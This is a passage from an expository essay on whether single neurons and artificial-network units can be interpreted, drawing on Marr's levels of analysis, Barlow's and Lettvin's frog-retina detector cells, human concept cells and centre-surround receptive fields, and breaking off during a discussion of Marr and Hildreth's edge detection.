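# Should individual neurons be interpretable? Marr's levels of analysis and the limits of single-unit explanation

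## The question and Marr's three levels

Neuroscientists record the activity of single neurons in living brains. AI researchers inspect single units of artificial neural networks, which are programs made of many simple elements whose connections are adjusted during training. Much of this work aims at single-unit explanation, which means explaining what the whole system does by describing what each unit responds to or does. Researchers have long disputed whether brains or artificial networks can be explained this way. The best-known sceptical position comes from David Marr, a vision scientist at MIT who died in 1980. He held that understanding a system such as the brain requires explaining it at three levels, only one of which is the hardware.

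Eyal Dechter (2012) put the question compactly in a blog post, *Should neurons be interpretable?* Critics of cognitive neuroscience often blame its instruments: functional MRI is too slow, sensors on the scalp blur signals from too wide an area, and electrodes in the tissue pick up too few cells. Dechter pointed out that this complaint takes something for granted. It assumes that some description of the neural hardware exists which one could read as a description of cognition, and that researchers would have it if they recorded enough neurons and knew how the neurons connect. They could then say what the neurons stand for, be it features of the world, shares in a code spread over many cells, or errors of prediction. If no such description exists, better instruments will not produce it. Sceptics compare the brain to a computer, since nobody expects to learn how a computer works by watching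 its bits flip. (Dechter suspected that the comparison fails, because learning may change a brain neuron by neuron while programmers rewrite whole programs.)

### What a recording gives

A neuron signals to other cells with spikes, electrical pulses of about a millisecond that travel along its fibre. Spikes look much alike, so physiologists usually reduce a recording to a firing rate, the number of spikes per second, and search for the stimuli that change it. In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from the visual cortex of a cat. According to *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, they used spots of light and dark borrowed from work on the retina, but the cells did not respond. After several hours with one cell, they inserted a glass slide with a black dot into the projector, and the cell fired in a long burst. The cell was responding to the faint line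 cast by the slide's edge as it moved, not to the dot.

A neuron's receptive field is the region and pattern of stimulation that changes its firing. For the cells that Hubel and Wiesel called simple cells, the field consists of parallel strips, and light raises the firing rate in some strips and lowers it in others. Marr (1976) noted in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* that these effects roughly add up, so one can roughly predict the cell's response to a pattern from the layout of its field.

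A tuning curve is narrower. It plots a neuron's average firing rate against one variable, such as the orientation of a bar. *Understanding multivariate brain activity*, a simulation study, uses a typical formula for cells in the visual cortex:

g(s) = 1 + 19 · exp(2 · (cos(π(s − φ)/90) − 1))

Here s is the bar's orientation in degrees and φ is the cell's preferred orientation. The model cell fires 20 spikes per second when the bar is at the preferred orientation, about 13 when it is tilted 20 degrees away, and barely more than the resting rate of 1 when it is at right angles.

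The orientation that such a cell encodes best may differ from the one that makes it fire most. The tuning curve is flat at its peak, so a small tilt there hardly changes the firing rate, while the same tilt on the flanks changes it a good deal. Butts and Goldman (2006), in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, calculated how much information a neuron's responses carry about each stimulus. For a model neuron with a bell-shaped curve and little noise, the best-encoded stimuli lay 37 degrees to either side of the peak, close to the steepest part of the curve. With four times the noise, the best-encoded stimulus was at the peak itself, even though the average responses were identical. We therefore need to know how noisy a cell is to say which stimuli it encodes best, and we also need to know which discriminations the animal has to make to say what the cell contributes.

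The word "represents" hides a similar gap. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word. In the most permissive sense, a state represents whatever it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents excitement. A stricter sense requires that the information matter to the organism's goals, be in a format that later stages could use, or both. The signals leaving the eye, for instance, contain the identity of the object in view, but a simple readout could extract it only after much further processing. In the strictest sense, later stages must actually use the information. Baker and colleagues give the example of the simple cell, which in the permissive sense plausibly represents an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a small element of a texture all at once. Choosing among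 these requires finding out what the rest of the brain does with the signal. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) concludes that researchers have to judge a representation's function by causes and effects, which correlations alone cannot establish.

### Three claims in one word

Someone who calls a unit interpretable may be making any of three claims:

1. One can describe the unit's response, well enough to predict its activity for inputs nobody has yet tried.
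2. Removing the unit has a predictable effect on what the system does.
3. One can state the unit's role in terms of the task, as when one says that a part of a calculator holds the carried digit.

In practice, people use "interpretable" to mean more than one thing. The LessWrong post *the case for radical optimism about interpretability* openly uses it as a catch-all for both understanding the algorithms a system implements and being able to change its internal states with predictable results.

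However, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects cases from brains and artificial networks in which one of these claims holds without another. Experimenters can decode the category of a viewed object from activity in many parts of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorize the object. A good description of a response (the first claim) is therefore weak evidence about what would happen without the unit. Removing part of a system also has no single effect. When experimenters briefly silence a certain song region in a zebra finch, singing breaks down at once, but when they destroy the same region permanently, the bird recovers. The immediate breakdown reflects the shock to downstream circuits as well as the loss of whatever the region itself does.

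The second claim does not establish the third either. Cutting a calculator's power lead always stops it from adding, but the lead does not do the addition. Hu and colleagues call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role. They argue that to establish a role, researchers have to say which operation the part performs and then test predictions that competing accounts would not make. Dechter's question is about the third claim, since a description readable as cognition has to mention what the cognition is for. Marr's challenge to single-unit explanation also concerns the third claim.

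### The cash register

Marr (1982), in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the first chapter of his book *Vision*, introduced his levels with a supermarket cash register.

At the computational level one states what the device computes and why that is the right thing to compute. A cash register adds. It could have multiplied the prices, and the reason it should not lies in what shoppers and shopkeepers take to be a fair bill. Marr wrote this down as four rules:

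1. Buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing together with something costs the same as buying the something.
2. The order in which the goods reach the cashier makes no difference to the total.
3. Sorting the goods into two piles and paying for each separately makes no difference either.
4. Buying an item and returning it for a refund costs nothing overall.

In algebra these are the rule for zero, commutativity, associativity and the existence of inverses. Marr says that they define addition, which is slightly too strong. A register that cubed the prices, added the cubes and took the cube root would satisfy all four rules but charge $1.26 for two one-dollar items. A further rule, that two identical items cost twice as much as one, excludes this register. The error doesn't affect Marr's point that the argument for addition refers only to shopping, not to the inside of the machine.

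At the algorithmic level, one chooses a representation for the numbers and a procedure that turns input into output. The number thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Each notation makes some facts easy to see and others hard. Powers of ten are easy to recognize in Arabic numerals, while powers of two are easier to recognize in binary. The notation also constrains the procedure. One adds 37 and 25 in Arabic numerals by starting from the right, adding 7 and 5 to get 12, writing the 2 and carrying the 1. The same method works in binary, where 100101 plus 11001 gives 111110, but it fails for Roman numerals, which have no columns to carry between. There are usually several possible procedures for a given notation, some faster and some more tolerant of errors.

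The implementation level is the physical one. A child who adds on paper from right to left, carrying digits, may be running the same algorithm as the wires and transistors of a cash register. Marr's most extreme example is a machine that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built from Tinkertoys, a children's construction set of wooden parts. It plays noughts and crosses using the standard algorithm that cannot lose.

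The scheme at first had four levels. Marr and Poggio (1976), in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, separated mechanisms from the hardware that realizes them. In his working paper of the same year, Marr gives adders, multipliers and memories as examples of mechanisms, and transistors, neurons and synapses as examples of components. He illustrates the scheme with the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into its frequencies. An engineer with digital memory, adders and multipliers would compute it with a serial algorithm, the fast Fourier transform, while an engineer with a laser and photographic plates would compute the same transform with a parallel optical method. The extra level matters for single units because it places neurons below mechanisms, among the components. Someone could know everything about a transistor without knowing that it is part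 of an adder, and could understand the adder without knowing that the machine is computing a Fourier transform.

Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, recalled that the framework grew out of long discussions with Marr in the spring of 1976. They started from the levels that Poggio and Werner Reichardt had used for the fly's visual system: cells and circuits, algorithms, and behaviour. Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with computation. The top level therefore required an argument from the task about why a computation is the right one, rather than a record of observed behaviour.

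### What Marr said about neurons

Marr's scepticism came partly from his own work. In 1969 he published a theory of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, in which each of its 15 million Purkinje cells could learn more than 200 patterns. He later thought that something like the theory might well be correct, but it disappointed him because it did not help anyone program a mechanical arm. It implied that a versatile arm would need a large, simple memory somewhere, but did not explain why or what the memory should contain. He made the same complaint about recordings from the visual system. If physiologists found a cell that fires only at the sight of one's grandmother, they would know that it exists, but not why it exists or how to construct one from the outputs of cells already known.

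Marr used programming as a test of understanding. If researchers really knew how the brain detects an edge or a hand, he thought, they should be able to write a program that does the same. But building a system that works doesn't prove that its builders can explain it. Poggio observed that machines can now learn to recognize objects although nobody understands which algorithms they use.

Marr famously wrote that trying to understand perception by studying only neurons is like trying to understand flight by studying only feathers, and that "it just cannot be done". The structure of feathers makes sense only once one understands aerodynamics. Marr still considered neurons part of the explanation of perception, as feathers are part of the explanation of flight. He thought the wiring of the retina explains how its cells come to respond as they do, but explaining why their receptive fields are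 circular requires mathematics about the filtering of images. He assigned some facts about vision mainly to the hardware, including afterimages and the fact that a mixture of three primaries can match any colour, which follows mostly from our having three types of cone. The Necker cube, a line drawing that flips between two apparent orientations, needs both kinds of account. Part of the explanation must be a neural network with two stable states, but few people would accept an explanation that didn't mention that the drawing fits two different cubes.

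Marr wrote that the three levels are coupled, but "only loosely". The task and the hardware both influence the choice of algorithm, but a wide choice remains at each level. He placed neurophysiology mostly at the implementation level, though he thought it could also help identify the representations a brain uses. He urged "extreme caution" in inferring algorithms and representations from recordings, particularly without a clear idea of what information the system needs to represent and which processes it needs to carry out. In the last chapter of *Vision*, *In Defense of the Approach*, an imaginary objector asks whether the levels are really independent, and Marr answers "Not really". In the same chapter, he rejects the physiologist Horace Barlow's doctrine that describing what single cells do is enough for understanding the nervous system, though he agrees with Barlow that nothing else in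 the brain reads the cells' activity.

Marr also advised researchers to make sure that their representations and algorithms are sensible and fit the psychological evidence before turning to neurons. This advice does not follow from the loose coupling between levels, and Poggio later stressed the opposite, that researchers have to study nervous systems at all levels at once.

### Two arguments, and what each can show

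Marr's case against relying on units alone contains two separate arguments, and they do not have the same force.

A description of hardware leaves out why the system computes what it does. Marr's work with Poggio on stereo vision illustrates this better than his cash register example, because the hardware is a brain. To judge depth from two eyes, a visual system has to match each point in the left image with the right point in the other, and many false matches are possible. Marr derived two constraints from the physical world. A mark on a surface can be in only one place at a time, so each point gets at most one match. Matter is cohesive, so depth changes smoothly almost everywhere. A network can implement both constraints, with inhibitory connections between rival matches and excitatory ones between neighbouring matches at the same depth. An anatomist with a perfect wiring diagram would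 find those connections, but to see why they produce correct answers, she would also need the two facts about surfaces, which are not in the diagram.

The other argument is that many algorithms can carry out the same computation, and many mechanisms can implement the same algorithm. For stereo vision, for example, Marr and Poggio published two different matching algorithms, in 1976 and 1979, based on the same computational theory. Marr reports that experiments on what people see, rather than recordings from neurons, showed that the brain does not use the first algorithm and supported the second.

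This second argument runs from the top down. Knowing that a device adds does not tell anyone whether it carries digits or uses transistors. But someone can still open an electronic computer and find out what it does, even though computers can also be made of wood. If inspection fails, it must fail for some other reason, and Marr gives two. The first is size. Marr saw no point in trying to understand a fast Fourier transform through the transistors of the IBM 370 that runs it, because it is "too difficult". The second, which is behind his call for caution, is that an investigator who does not know what the system has to represent will not recognize a representation when she records one. Both are matters of degree. More computing power and better methods may reduce the first problem, and the second weakens once the investigator has a good idea of the task. How much can be learned by inspecting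 units is therefore partly an empirical question, and the answer should depend on how much the investigators knew beforehand.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the inner workings of artificial networks, have inherited Marr's vocabulary along with the dispute. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines the field as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms that people can understand, which puts its goal at Marr's algorithmic level. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) argues that the field is at its best at the implementation level, showing how particular weights and activations realize particular functions, and grants only that it could in principle identify the algorithms. Trained networks also complicate the computational level, because a network may only approximate the computation that best describes it, whereas a cash register adds exactly. *Whither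 symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that if a network behaves very nearly like a system of symbols and rules, describing it that way still helps to explain its behaviour, even if its internal mechanism contains no symbols.

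## Detector cells in the frog's retina and the human brain

In *Summation and inhibition in the frog's retina* (1953), Horace Barlow reported recordings from the frog's ganglion cells, the last stage of the retina. Their fibres form the optic nerve, so everything the brain receives from the eye passes through them. In a later account, which Marr quotes at length in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, Barlow described one type of cell that responded best to a black disc moved rapidly to and fro. The disc was about a degree across, roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length, and the cell kept firing as long as it moved. An intact frog that sees the same disc turns towards it, jumps and snaps. Barlow called the cells "bug detectors" and suggested that much of the machinery for feeding might lie in the retina rather than in a brain centre too complicated for physiologists to understand.

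Single-unit explanation has no better case than the frog's detector cell. One sentence can describe the cell's response, the response matches something the frog does, and the frog's need for such a cell is obvious.

### Four kinds of fibre

Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959), in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, recorded from living frogs at MIT. They started from how a frog lives. It hunts by sight but ignores things that keep still, so it will starve surrounded by food that does not move. It leaps at anything that is the size of an insect and moves like one, and it escapes by jumping to a darker place. Earlier physiologists had mostly tested ganglion cells with small spots of light and sorted them by whether they fired when the light came on, went off, or both. Lettvin and colleagues thought these results could be true but misleading, because a spot has a size, an edge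 and a curvature as well as a brightness.

They therefore placed an aluminium hemisphere, 14 inches across, around the frog's eye. An experimenter slid small objects on magnets over its inner surface by moving a larger magnet by hand outside. For each fibre they looked for the stimulus that produced the most firing, then varied everything else about it to find out which property mattered. Almost all the fibres fell into four classes.

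| Class | What makes it fire | Receptive field | Conduction speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast detector | A sharp edge, moving or still, lighter or darker than the background | About 2° | 0.2 to 0.5 m/s |
| Convexity detector | A small dark object with a curved boundary that moves against the background | Larger (7° in one example) | 0.2 to 0.5 m/s |
| Moving-edge detector | Any edge, but only while it moves | About 12° | About 2 m/s |
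| Dimming detector | A drop in light over a wide area | About 15° | About 10 m/s |

The convexity detectors impressed Lettvin and colleagues most. A fibre did not respond to a dark square wider than its receptive field when the square entered straight edge first, but it responded well when the square entered corner first. If a small object moved into the field and stopped, the fibre kept firing, but a tenth of a second of darkness permanently stopped the firing. In the best-known test, the experimenters waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass, taken from a frog's point of view, in front of the eye, and the fibre did not respond. It responded strongly when they used a magnet to move a fly-sized object across the photograph. When they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together, the response disappeared. Lettvin and colleagues admitted they were tempted to call these fibres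 "bug perceivers".

Lettvin and his colleagues did not measure the response as a function of the stimulus. They explained that isolating even the effect of curvature would require trying every arrangement of three spots, moving in many different ways. They preferred to name the quality that excited each fibre most. The name can still be used to predict whether the fibre will fire in response to a new stimulus, and the photograph test shows that such predictions can be good, but it does not predict how much the fibre will fire.

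### What the physiologists already knew

The results of Lettvin and colleagues depended largely on their choice of stimuli. They used things a frog would eat and things it would flee from, and they credited Oliver Selfridge, who had built machines that recognize patterns, with helping to prompt the experiment. They compared the eye to a man who watches the sky and reports types of cloud in code. Anyone who can see the same sky can work out the code, but testing him with flashes of light would not help.

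Barlow's recollections show how an investigator can overlook a cell's selectivity while testing for something else. In *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons* (1969), he recalled that at first he did not believe much of what Lettvin's group reported, including the claim that some ganglion cells respond to movement in one direction and not in the other. Then he remembered that he had once looked for something similar. Each eye of a frog drives tracking movements in only one direction, and he had checked whether its ganglion cells respond only to that direction. They did not, so he gave up the hypothesis. Some cells had seemed to prefer a direction, though usually not the one he was testing for, and he had dismissed these as "funny" results. He became fully convinced only when he and R. M. Hill found direction-selective cells in the rabbit.

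The frog experiments also left open which cells detect bugs. Barlow had attributed bug detection to the cells that fire both when a light comes on and when it goes off. Lettvin and colleagues identified those cells with their moving-edge detectors, and applied the term "bug perceivers" to the convexity detectors, a different class with much thinner fibres. Both classes respond to small, dark moving objects. Deciding between them would require silencing each class in turn and watching the frog hunt, which neither Barlow nor Lettvin's group did.

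The recordings also did not explain how the signal makes the frog snap. The fibres end in the optic tectum, a region of the midbrain, where each class forms its own layer with a map of the retina, and the four maps line up. When the experimenters cut the optic nerve, the fibres had grown back to the right places in the right layers after about three months. But the cells deeper in the tectum, which receive these signals, performed none of the four operations, and their smallest receptive fields were more than 30 degrees wide. Other fibres run from the brain back to the retina and seemed to change how sensitive the ganglion cells are. A complete account of the "bug perceiver" would have to include that influence too.

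### Barlow's neuron doctrine

Barlow did not stop at descriptions of responses. He wanted to know how a cell comes to have a trigger feature, meaning the pattern that excites it selectively. Hubel and Wiesel had suggested that cells in the visual cortex add up the signals of a well-chosen set of earlier cells. For the rabbit's direction-selective cells, Barlow and William Levick added a veto. In his 1969 paper Barlow wrote the scheme as a logical formula, which in simplified notation is:

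cell fires = (A or B or C ...) and not (X or Y or Z ...)

A, B and C are earlier cells that excite this one, and X, Y and Z are earlier cells that can block it. The "or" lets the cell respond to movement anywhere in its receptive field. The "not" makes it selective for direction, because a spot moving the wrong way activates the inhibitory cells first, and their signal arrives in time to cancel the excitation. Barlow noted that the formula treats cells as simply on or off, which they are not.

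He also proposed that a cell's firing rate signals certainty. For example, a cell's trigger feature might be an increase in light, and its receptors might absorb 130 quanta per unit of time after averaging 100. If the light had not changed, a count that high would occur about twice in a thousand times. Barlow measured certainty as the negative logarithm of this probability, which is about 2.6 in base 10. If the average were 1,000 quanta, at least 30 extra would occur by chance about 18 times in a hundred, and the measure would fall to about 0.8. Barlow argued that animals need probabilities rather than light intensities to make decisions. Someone walking through a dark house towards a swing door, for instance, must weigh what he sees against how likely the door is to be open and how much it would hurt to walk into it. Levick and Barlow found response curves in the cat's retina that were roughly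 similar in shape to the curves this measure predicts, though the cells' firing levelled off at about 100 spikes per second.

In *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), Barlow gathered these ideas into five statements that he called dogmas. Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow*, a web page on his work, reproduces the short version. In paraphrase:

1. To understand what the nervous system does, one has to look at the interactions of cells, and not at anything larger or smaller.
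2. Sensory systems represent the stimulus as completely as they can with as few active cells as possible.
3. Experience, as well as development, matches the cells' trigger features to patterns that recur in the input.
4. Perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level cells, each standing for something about as complex as what a word stands for.
5. Rapid firing in such a cell means high certainty that its trigger feature is present.

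The short version of the first dogma is advice about where to look. The full version, which Marr quotes, goes much further and claims that a description of the activity a cell transmits to other cells, and of its response to what they transmit to it, is "complete enough" for functional understanding. Barlow argues that nothing else in the brain monitors or controls this activity, so it must be the basis on which the brain controls behaviour.

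Barlow's doctrine requires a description of each cell's inputs and outputs, so by his own standard the frog's "bug perceivers" were only half described until someone found out what the tectum does with their signals. The doctrine also does not imply that each person or object has its own cell, since the fourth dogma attributes perception to a small selection of cells.

Marr accepted Barlow's premise that nothing but the activity of cells controls behaviour, but rejected his conclusion that describing this activity is enough to understand the behaviour. A full description would contain every cause of the behaviour, but it wouldn't necessarily explain it. Similarly, a list of the currents in a cash register would contain every cause of the total on its display, but not explain why the machine adds.

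### Marr's reply

Marr had once shared the doctrine. He wrote that as a young man he believed truth was "basically neural", and his cerebellum theory came out of that belief. He gave up the belief after the theory didn't help with the mechanical arm, and came to think that even a grandmother cell would explain very little.

The grandmother cell was a joke among physiologists, but Marr had a similar real example. In 1972 Charles Gross and colleagues described cells in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system, that seemed to detect hands. Marr pointed out that this discovery did not enable anyone to program a hand-detector.

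Marr's years at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory taught him that a phrase like "edge detector" describes a result but leaves out the difficult part, which is how to get it. Physiologists had found cells that respond to edges, but hardly anyone suspected that finding edges in an image might be hard. The edges that matter for an object's shape often produce no usable change in brightness. Textured surfaces produce many meaningless edges, and even a clear edge tends to fade out along its length.

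Marr also argued from history that the 1970s had produced no discoveries as dramatic as those of the 1950s and 1960s, and that Hubel and Wiesel had turned to anatomy and Barlow to psychophysics, the measurement of what people can perceive. This is weaker evidence, because in 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported place cells, cells in the rat's hippocampus that fire when the animal is at a particular spot. Marr could have set these aside because they are about location and not, strictly speaking, perception, but their discovery suggests that recording from single cells was still productive. A lull of a few years might in any case reflect the electrodes available at the time.

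Marr's reply only partly fits the retina. Physiologists could say why the frog's detector cells exist, but they knew this from watching frogs eat, which supports Marr. However, Barlow and Levick did better at explaining how retinal cells work than he allowed. Their veto scheme came from recording single cells and could be written in a few lines of code. It helped that the cells they studied are only a few synapses from the photoreceptors. A hand-detector is many stages further on, and Marr's complaint is much stronger there.

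### Concept cells

Decades later, researchers recording from people's brains found something close to the cell in the joke. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, studied eight patients with epilepsy that drugs did not control. Surgeons had implanted electrodes to find where the seizures began, and thin wires at the tips could record individual neurons. The wires were in the medial temporal lobe, an inner part of the brain that includes the hippocampus and is essential for forming lasting memories.

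In a first session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, animals, objects and landmarks, chosen partly based on an interview with the patient. Later sessions showed three to eight views of each person or thing whose picture had excited a cell. Every picture appeared six times, for one second each time, and the patient pressed a key to report whether it showed a human face.

In the later sessions the team recorded 993 units: 343 single neurons and 650 "multi-units", the mixed signals of several neurons that the software could not separate. A unit counted as responsive if a picture raised its firing to more than five standard deviations above the resting average. About 13 percent of the units (132) met this strict standard, and on average each of these responded to only 2.8 percent of the pictures.

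To test whether a unit responded to a person and not just to certain photographs, the researchers measured how well its spike counts separated pictures of that person from all the others. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. They compared the score with those of 99 randomly chosen sets of pictures, and called a unit invariant if its score was higher than all 99. Of the 132 responsive units, 51 met this criterion: 38 responded to people, six to landmarks, five to animals and two to foods.

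One neuron in the hippocampus fired for all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own and for none of the other pictures in a set of 87. It averaged almost five spikes within a third of a second and was nearly silent otherwise. Another patient had a neuron that fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, photographs of her in her Catwoman costume, and the written words "Halle Berry". It did not fire for other drawings or for pictures of Catwoman without Berry. Since a name looks nothing like a face, no visual pattern can explain why the neuron responded to both. The researchers tested written names in 18 of their 21 sessions, and eight units responded selectively to both a person or thing and its name.

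One patient's mistake provided even better evidence. The patient mistook the Baha'i Temple for the Sydney Opera House, and one multi-unit responded to pictures of both buildings, matching what the patient believed the pictures showed.

Researchers now call these neurons concept cells. In *Gnostic cells in the 21st century*, Quian Quiroga compares them with cells that earlier writers had imagined: William James's pontifical cells, Jerzy Konorski's gnostic cells, Lettvin's grandmother cells and Barlow's cardinal cells. The recordings roughly match Barlow's fourth dogma, in which a few cells are active and each stands for something about as complex as a word.

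### How many things excite one cell?

Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not claim to have found neurons that each stand for a single person. Their reasons were that some units responded to more than one person or object, that they could test only a tiny part of what a patient knows, and that finding a picture that activated a cell so quickly suggests that many pictures activate each cell.

Multi-unit recordings weaken the first reason. Eight of the 51 invariant units responded to two different people or things, but six of those eight were multi-units, which combine signals from more than one neuron. In a multi-unit, two neurons that each responded to only one person or thing would produce the same result.

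The third reason is better, and one can put numbers on it. Suppose a cell responds to a fraction *a* of all the things a patient can recognize, and the patient sees pictures of *n* of these things, chosen at random. The chance that at least one of them excites the cell is

1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ

Suppose, for illustration, that the patient recognizes 20,000 things. A cell devoted to one of them has *a* = 1/20,000, and a test with 94 pictures would find it about once in 200 attempts. Among 343 single neurons, one would expect to find one or two such cells. The researchers found 64 responsive single neurons, 30 of them invariant. To account for 64, the average neuron would have to respond to about 0.2 percent of what the patient recognizes, or about 44 of the 20,000 things.

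This estimate is rough and depends on disputable assumptions. The researchers picked pictures of celebrities and things the patients knew well, rather than a random sample. If the brain sets aside many more cells for familiar things, cells that respond to only one thing would turn up more often. But for this to explain the whole result, nearly a fifth of the neurons near the electrodes would have to be devoted to the 94 or so things in the morning's pictures. Another bias works in the opposite direction. An electrode detects a neuron only when the neuron fires, so it tends to miss the most selective ones, and the true average is probably lower than 0.2 percent.

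In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006) concluded from a probabilistic analysis of such recordings that the data fit a sparse code, in which each neuron responds selectively to a small fraction of stimuli. That fraction can still include dozens of people and places. The label "Jennifer Aniston neuron" therefore accurately describes the responses seen in half an hour of recording, but the neuron probably also responds to people or places that weren't tested.

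### One cell, one concept?

Cognitive scientists had already argued for years about whether single units can stand for concepts. Roy (2012) sets out the two sides in *A theory of the brain*. In a distributed representation, a concept is a pattern of activity over several neurons, and each neuron takes part in several concepts. In a localist representation, each neuron stands for one concept, so one can interpret its activity without knowing what the other neurons are doing. Grandmother cells are a special case of localist representation.

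Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, argued in 2009 that the brain codes objects and concepts with grandmother cells. His view allows more than one cell for each concept, so it is consistent with a person losing a neuron without forgetting her grandmother. David Plaut and James McClelland replied that a cell is localist only if it responds to just one class of things. The cells of the medial temporal lobe probably fail that test, and no recording of ordinary length could show that they pass it.

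Roy objects that the test is too strict. His example is a model that McClelland himself built with David Rumelhart in 1981, which recognizes printed words using separate layers of units for letter strokes, letters and words. The unit for T becomes active for every word that contains a T, but it still stands for T, and everybody regards the model as localist. A neuron may likewise stand for one thing even if it responds to many.

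This defence works for the model because McClelland and Rumelhart decided what each unit would stand for, but nobody assigned meanings to the neurons in a patient's hippocampus. Roy mentions one neuron that fired for a spider and a snake but not other animals, and another that fired for the Tower of Pisa and the Eiffel Tower but not other landmarks. One can invent a concept to fit almost any short list of pictures after the fact, as a localist could by saying that these neurons stand for frightening animals and famous towers. Such a label is informative only if it predicts the response to a picture the patient has not yet seen, and for most of these cells the session ended before anyone could check.

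Roy's strongest evidence is a 2010 experiment by Moran Cerf and colleagues. They found four neurons in each patient, each responding to a different picture. The patient then looked at two of these pictures superimposed, each half visible, and tried to strengthen one by thinking about it. Every tenth of a second, a computer compared the neurons' firing and made one picture clearer and the other fainter. Patients brought up the target picture in 596 of 864 trials, or 69 percent. They ended up with the wrong picture in 202 trials and ran out of time in 66.

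The experiment shows that the firing of cells like the Aniston cell depends on what the patient is attending to as well as on the picture in front of her. Roy goes further, concluding that when the Aniston cell fires, the computer can tell that the patient is thinking of Aniston, so the cell has a meaning of its own. The experiment does not fully support this, because the computer had only two candidates to choose between, and a neuron that also responded to forty people who were not in the experiment would have worked just as well. The computer also relied on comparing one neuron's firing with another's, so its success is weak evidence that each neuron can be read alone.

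### What the cells explain about memory

Recognizing Jennifer Aniston does not seem to require a Jennifer Aniston neuron. Quian Quiroga and colleagues note that patients who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides generally perceive images normally. Such patients can, however, lose the ability to form new lasting memories. The concept cells also start to respond only about 300 milliseconds after a picture appears. The researchers therefore suggested that the cells help to turn what a person sees into long-term memory, and that each cell comes to respond to certain faces, names and pictures because the person has encountered them together.

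The other properties of these cells fit that proposal. Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity*, argue that the cells tend to leave out sensory detail, which may suit a memory system. Someone who remembers meeting a friend needs to know who it was, while the neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, supplies what she looked like. Having few active cells should also reduce confusion between memories. If each person excites a random half of the neurons, any two people share about half of their active neurons, and what one learns about the first can easily become linked to the second. If each person excites a random one in 500, they share almost none. This is the kind of reason Marr asked for at the computational level, because it comes from what a memory has to do and would hold equally well if nobody had ever recorded a concept cell.

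The responses can also change with context and repetition. The Aniston neuron did not respond to photographs of Aniston with the actor Brad Pitt. Pedreira, Mormann and colleagues (2009), in *Responses of Human Medial Temporal Lobe Neurons Are Modulated by Stimulus Repetition*, found that firing consistently declines as the same picture is repeated. Neither effect would occur if a neuron's firing depended only on whether a particular person was in the picture. The decline with repetition might mean that the cells also register how new something is, or merely that the signals reaching them get weaker.

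The 2005 recordings do not explain how memories form. The patients already knew who Halle Berry was, so the electrodes recorded only the result of learning. The recordings do not show which connections changed so that her face and her written name came to excite the same neuron, or how other parts of the brain use that neuron's spikes when the patient later thinks of her. The researchers also did not silence a concept cell to see whether the patient forgot anything. Much of the evidence that this part of the brain matters for memory comes from patients who lost parts of it on both sides, and injuries that large cannot show what a single neuron contributes.

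## Several explanations of one receptive field

The frog's detector cells clearly help it catch food, but the purpose of many ganglion cells in mammals is not so obvious. The receptive fields of these cells consist of a small disc and a ring around it. In an on-centre cell, light on the disc raises the firing rate and light on the ring lowers it. An off-centre cell has the opposite arrangement. Uniform light over the whole field changes the rate only a little, because the two effects nearly cancel.

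Physiologists can closely match the sensitivity of X cells, a common class of these centre-surround cells, at each point of the receptive field by subtracting a wide bell-shaped curve from a narrow one. Marr wanted a mathematical reason for these retinal cells as well as a wiring diagram. Theorists have offered at least three reasons, all consistent with the same description.

### One row of numbers

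Take a row of six light intensities in which a dark surface meets a bright one between the third point and the fourth.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Second difference | | 0 | 10 | −10 | 0 | |
| Intensity minus the mean of its neighbours | | 0 | −5 | 5 | 0 | |

The second difference is the left neighbour, minus twice the point itself, plus the right neighbour. It measures how sharply the slope changes. The last row is what a simple on-centre cell would compute, with one point as its centre and the two neighbours as its surround. It is always exactly −½ times the second difference, whatever the intensities:

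I₀ − ½(I₋₁ + I₊₁) = −½(I₋₁ − 2I₀ + I₊₁)

Someone looking for edges would use the sign change between positions 3 and 4. Someone sending the image down an expensive cable would like the zeros, and could send just the first two intensities and the four differences in the last row, which are enough to recover the rest. A statistician would call the same differences the errors left after guessing that each point equals the mean of its neighbours. Meister (2004) used this formula in lecture slides on the retina, where he labelled the result a deviation from prediction and noted that it enhances edges. We could not determine which of the three purposes these outputs serve even from a perfect recording of them.

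### Edges as zero-crossings

In *Theory of Edge Detection*, Marr and Hildreth (1980) took the task of early vision to be describing where the intensity of an image changes, because these changes often correspond to contours, creases, marks and shadows in the world. They then derived a filter for this task in three steps.

The first step is to blur the image. Intensity changes occur at many scales, and no single filter handles all of them well, so they blurred the image by several amounts and treated each version separately. A good blur should pass only a narrow range of spatial frequencies, measured in light-dark cycles per degree of the visual field. It should also average only nearby points, because the physical causes of intensity changes are local. These requirements conflict, and the bell-shaped Gaussian curve is the best compromise.

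Marr and Hildreth next took the second derivative. Intensity changes fastest at an edge, so its first derivative peaks there and its second derivative passes through zero. They called these places zero-crossings.

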